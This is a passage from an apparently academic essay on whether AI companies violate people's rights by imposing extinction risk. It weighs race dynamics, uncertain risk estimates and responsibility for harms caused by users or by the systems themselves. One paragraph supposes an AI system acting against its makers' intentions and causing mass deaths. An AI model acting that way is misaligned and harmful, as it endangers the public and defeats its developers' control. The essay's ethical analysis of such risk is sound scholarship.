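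Bostrom could reply that doctors treat unconscious patients without asking, on the assumption that they would agree. This is a fair comparison for babies and for people whom nobody could consult. But most adults can be asked, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that counting only people now alive is the correct moral stance. It is still a natural stance for a question about rights, since only people who exist can hold a right against the company.

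### If someone else would build it anyway

A careful company may believe that if it stopped, a reckless one would take its place. Everyone would then face at least as much risk, so the company's decision to continue would seem to make nobody worse off. Similarly, if one of two men is certain to play Russian roulette on the sleeper, the sleeper would prefer the man with fewer bullets in his gun.

This argument works only if the careful company replaces the reckless one. Suppose the reckless company's system carries a 2% risk and the careful company's a 1% risk. If the careful company persuades or forces its rival to stop, the risk falls from 2% to 1%. If both launch, and their risks are independent, it rises to 2.98%. The careful company therefore reduces the risk only if it has a chance of about 50% or more of making its rival stop.

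The industry's history does not make this look likely. Häggström explains that OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and later xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. The founders may each have had good reason to think they would be more careful, but the number of competitors grew. Häggström says the companies' expectation that others will go ahead explains their behaviour but does not excuse it.

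A constraint against killing doesn't usually disappear because someone else would do the killing, as in Rawling's example of the angry mob. The company would therefore need a stronger justification than that its rival would impose the same risk. If its entry would greatly reduce the danger to everyone, threshold deontologists could allow it, and on McCarthy's view the benefit to each person could justify infringing that person's right.

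Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or towards less cooperative countries. This is a reason for governments to be careful about how they impose a ban, but it is a weaker objection to a leading company slowing down by itself. Bostrom calls it relatively attractive for a company to use its lead over competitors for extra safety work, though he notes that such leads now last only a few months.

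### If the probabilities are guesswork

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from about 3% this century to more than 50% within a decade. If these estimates are only hunches, perhaps they can't support a rights claim against anyone. A man who sincerely believes that he kills strangers by stepping on cracks in the pavement does not endanger them. Critics also say that the benefits of AI are far more certain than its dangers, so restricting it now would give up real benefits for imaginary safety.

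Unlike the man on the pavement, the developers have some evidence of danger. It includes the judgement of many people who build these systems, arguments about how a capable system might behave, and the lack of any reliable method of showing that such a system is safe. This evidence may well be weak, but even weak evidence matters when the harm is so large. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 5% chance that the people who warn of extinction are right to put the risk at 10%. Its own estimate of the risk should then be at least 0.5%, which means more than 41 million expected deaths.

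Uncertainty about a danger is also no excuse for someone who creates it. If the roulette player had found the revolver in a drawer and did not know how many bullets it held, he would have had no right to treat the number as zero. Druzin and colleagues note that even the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, since the developers have the information. International law doesn't yet go that far. In its 2010 judgment in a dispute about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice found that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

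The objection is stronger against very small probabilities. Someone can always invent a story in which a harmless product destroys the world, and if every such story gave people a claim, the problem of paralysis would return. A reasonable rule might require independent evidence that the danger is real and that the act adds to it. A rough estimate of 1% that many informed people take seriously could meet that standard, but an estimate of one in a million would not if it were based only on the fact that nobody can rule the disaster out.

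### If the harm would come through others

An AI catastrophe would happen either because a person misused a system, for example to design a virus, or because the system acted in ways its makers did not intend. In either case, the company that made the system would not itself have killed anyone. We usually hold a murderer responsible for a killing, not the shop that sold him the knife. A constraint against killing may therefore be weaker, or not apply, when the danger comes through someone else's decision.

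The knife seller is innocent mainly because each knife adds very little to the danger and people need knives. A laboratory that sent samples of a deadly virus to anyone who asked would endanger the public, even though the recipients decided what to do with them. Perhaps the constraint against enabling others to kill is weaker than the constraint against killing. Even if that reduced T from 100 to 10, the company would still have to expect to save 830 million people to justify a 1% risk of extinction.

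The argument is even weaker if the system itself does the harm. A man who releases a tiger in a town can't blame the tiger, because tigers are not morally responsible for what they do. If AI systems aren't responsible either, the company can't shift the blame for the deaths to its system. If some future system were responsible for its choices, the company would still share responsibility for the deaths, as someone who knowingly lets a dangerous prisoner out of his cell shares responsibility for what the prisoner does.

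Druzin and colleagues argue that people who design a complex system knowing that they can't predict its effects should bear more responsibility for going ahead, not less. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Because so many parties are involved, each person's complaint against any one company may be weaker than the sleeper's complaint against the shooter, but the companies cannot all escape it by blaming one another.
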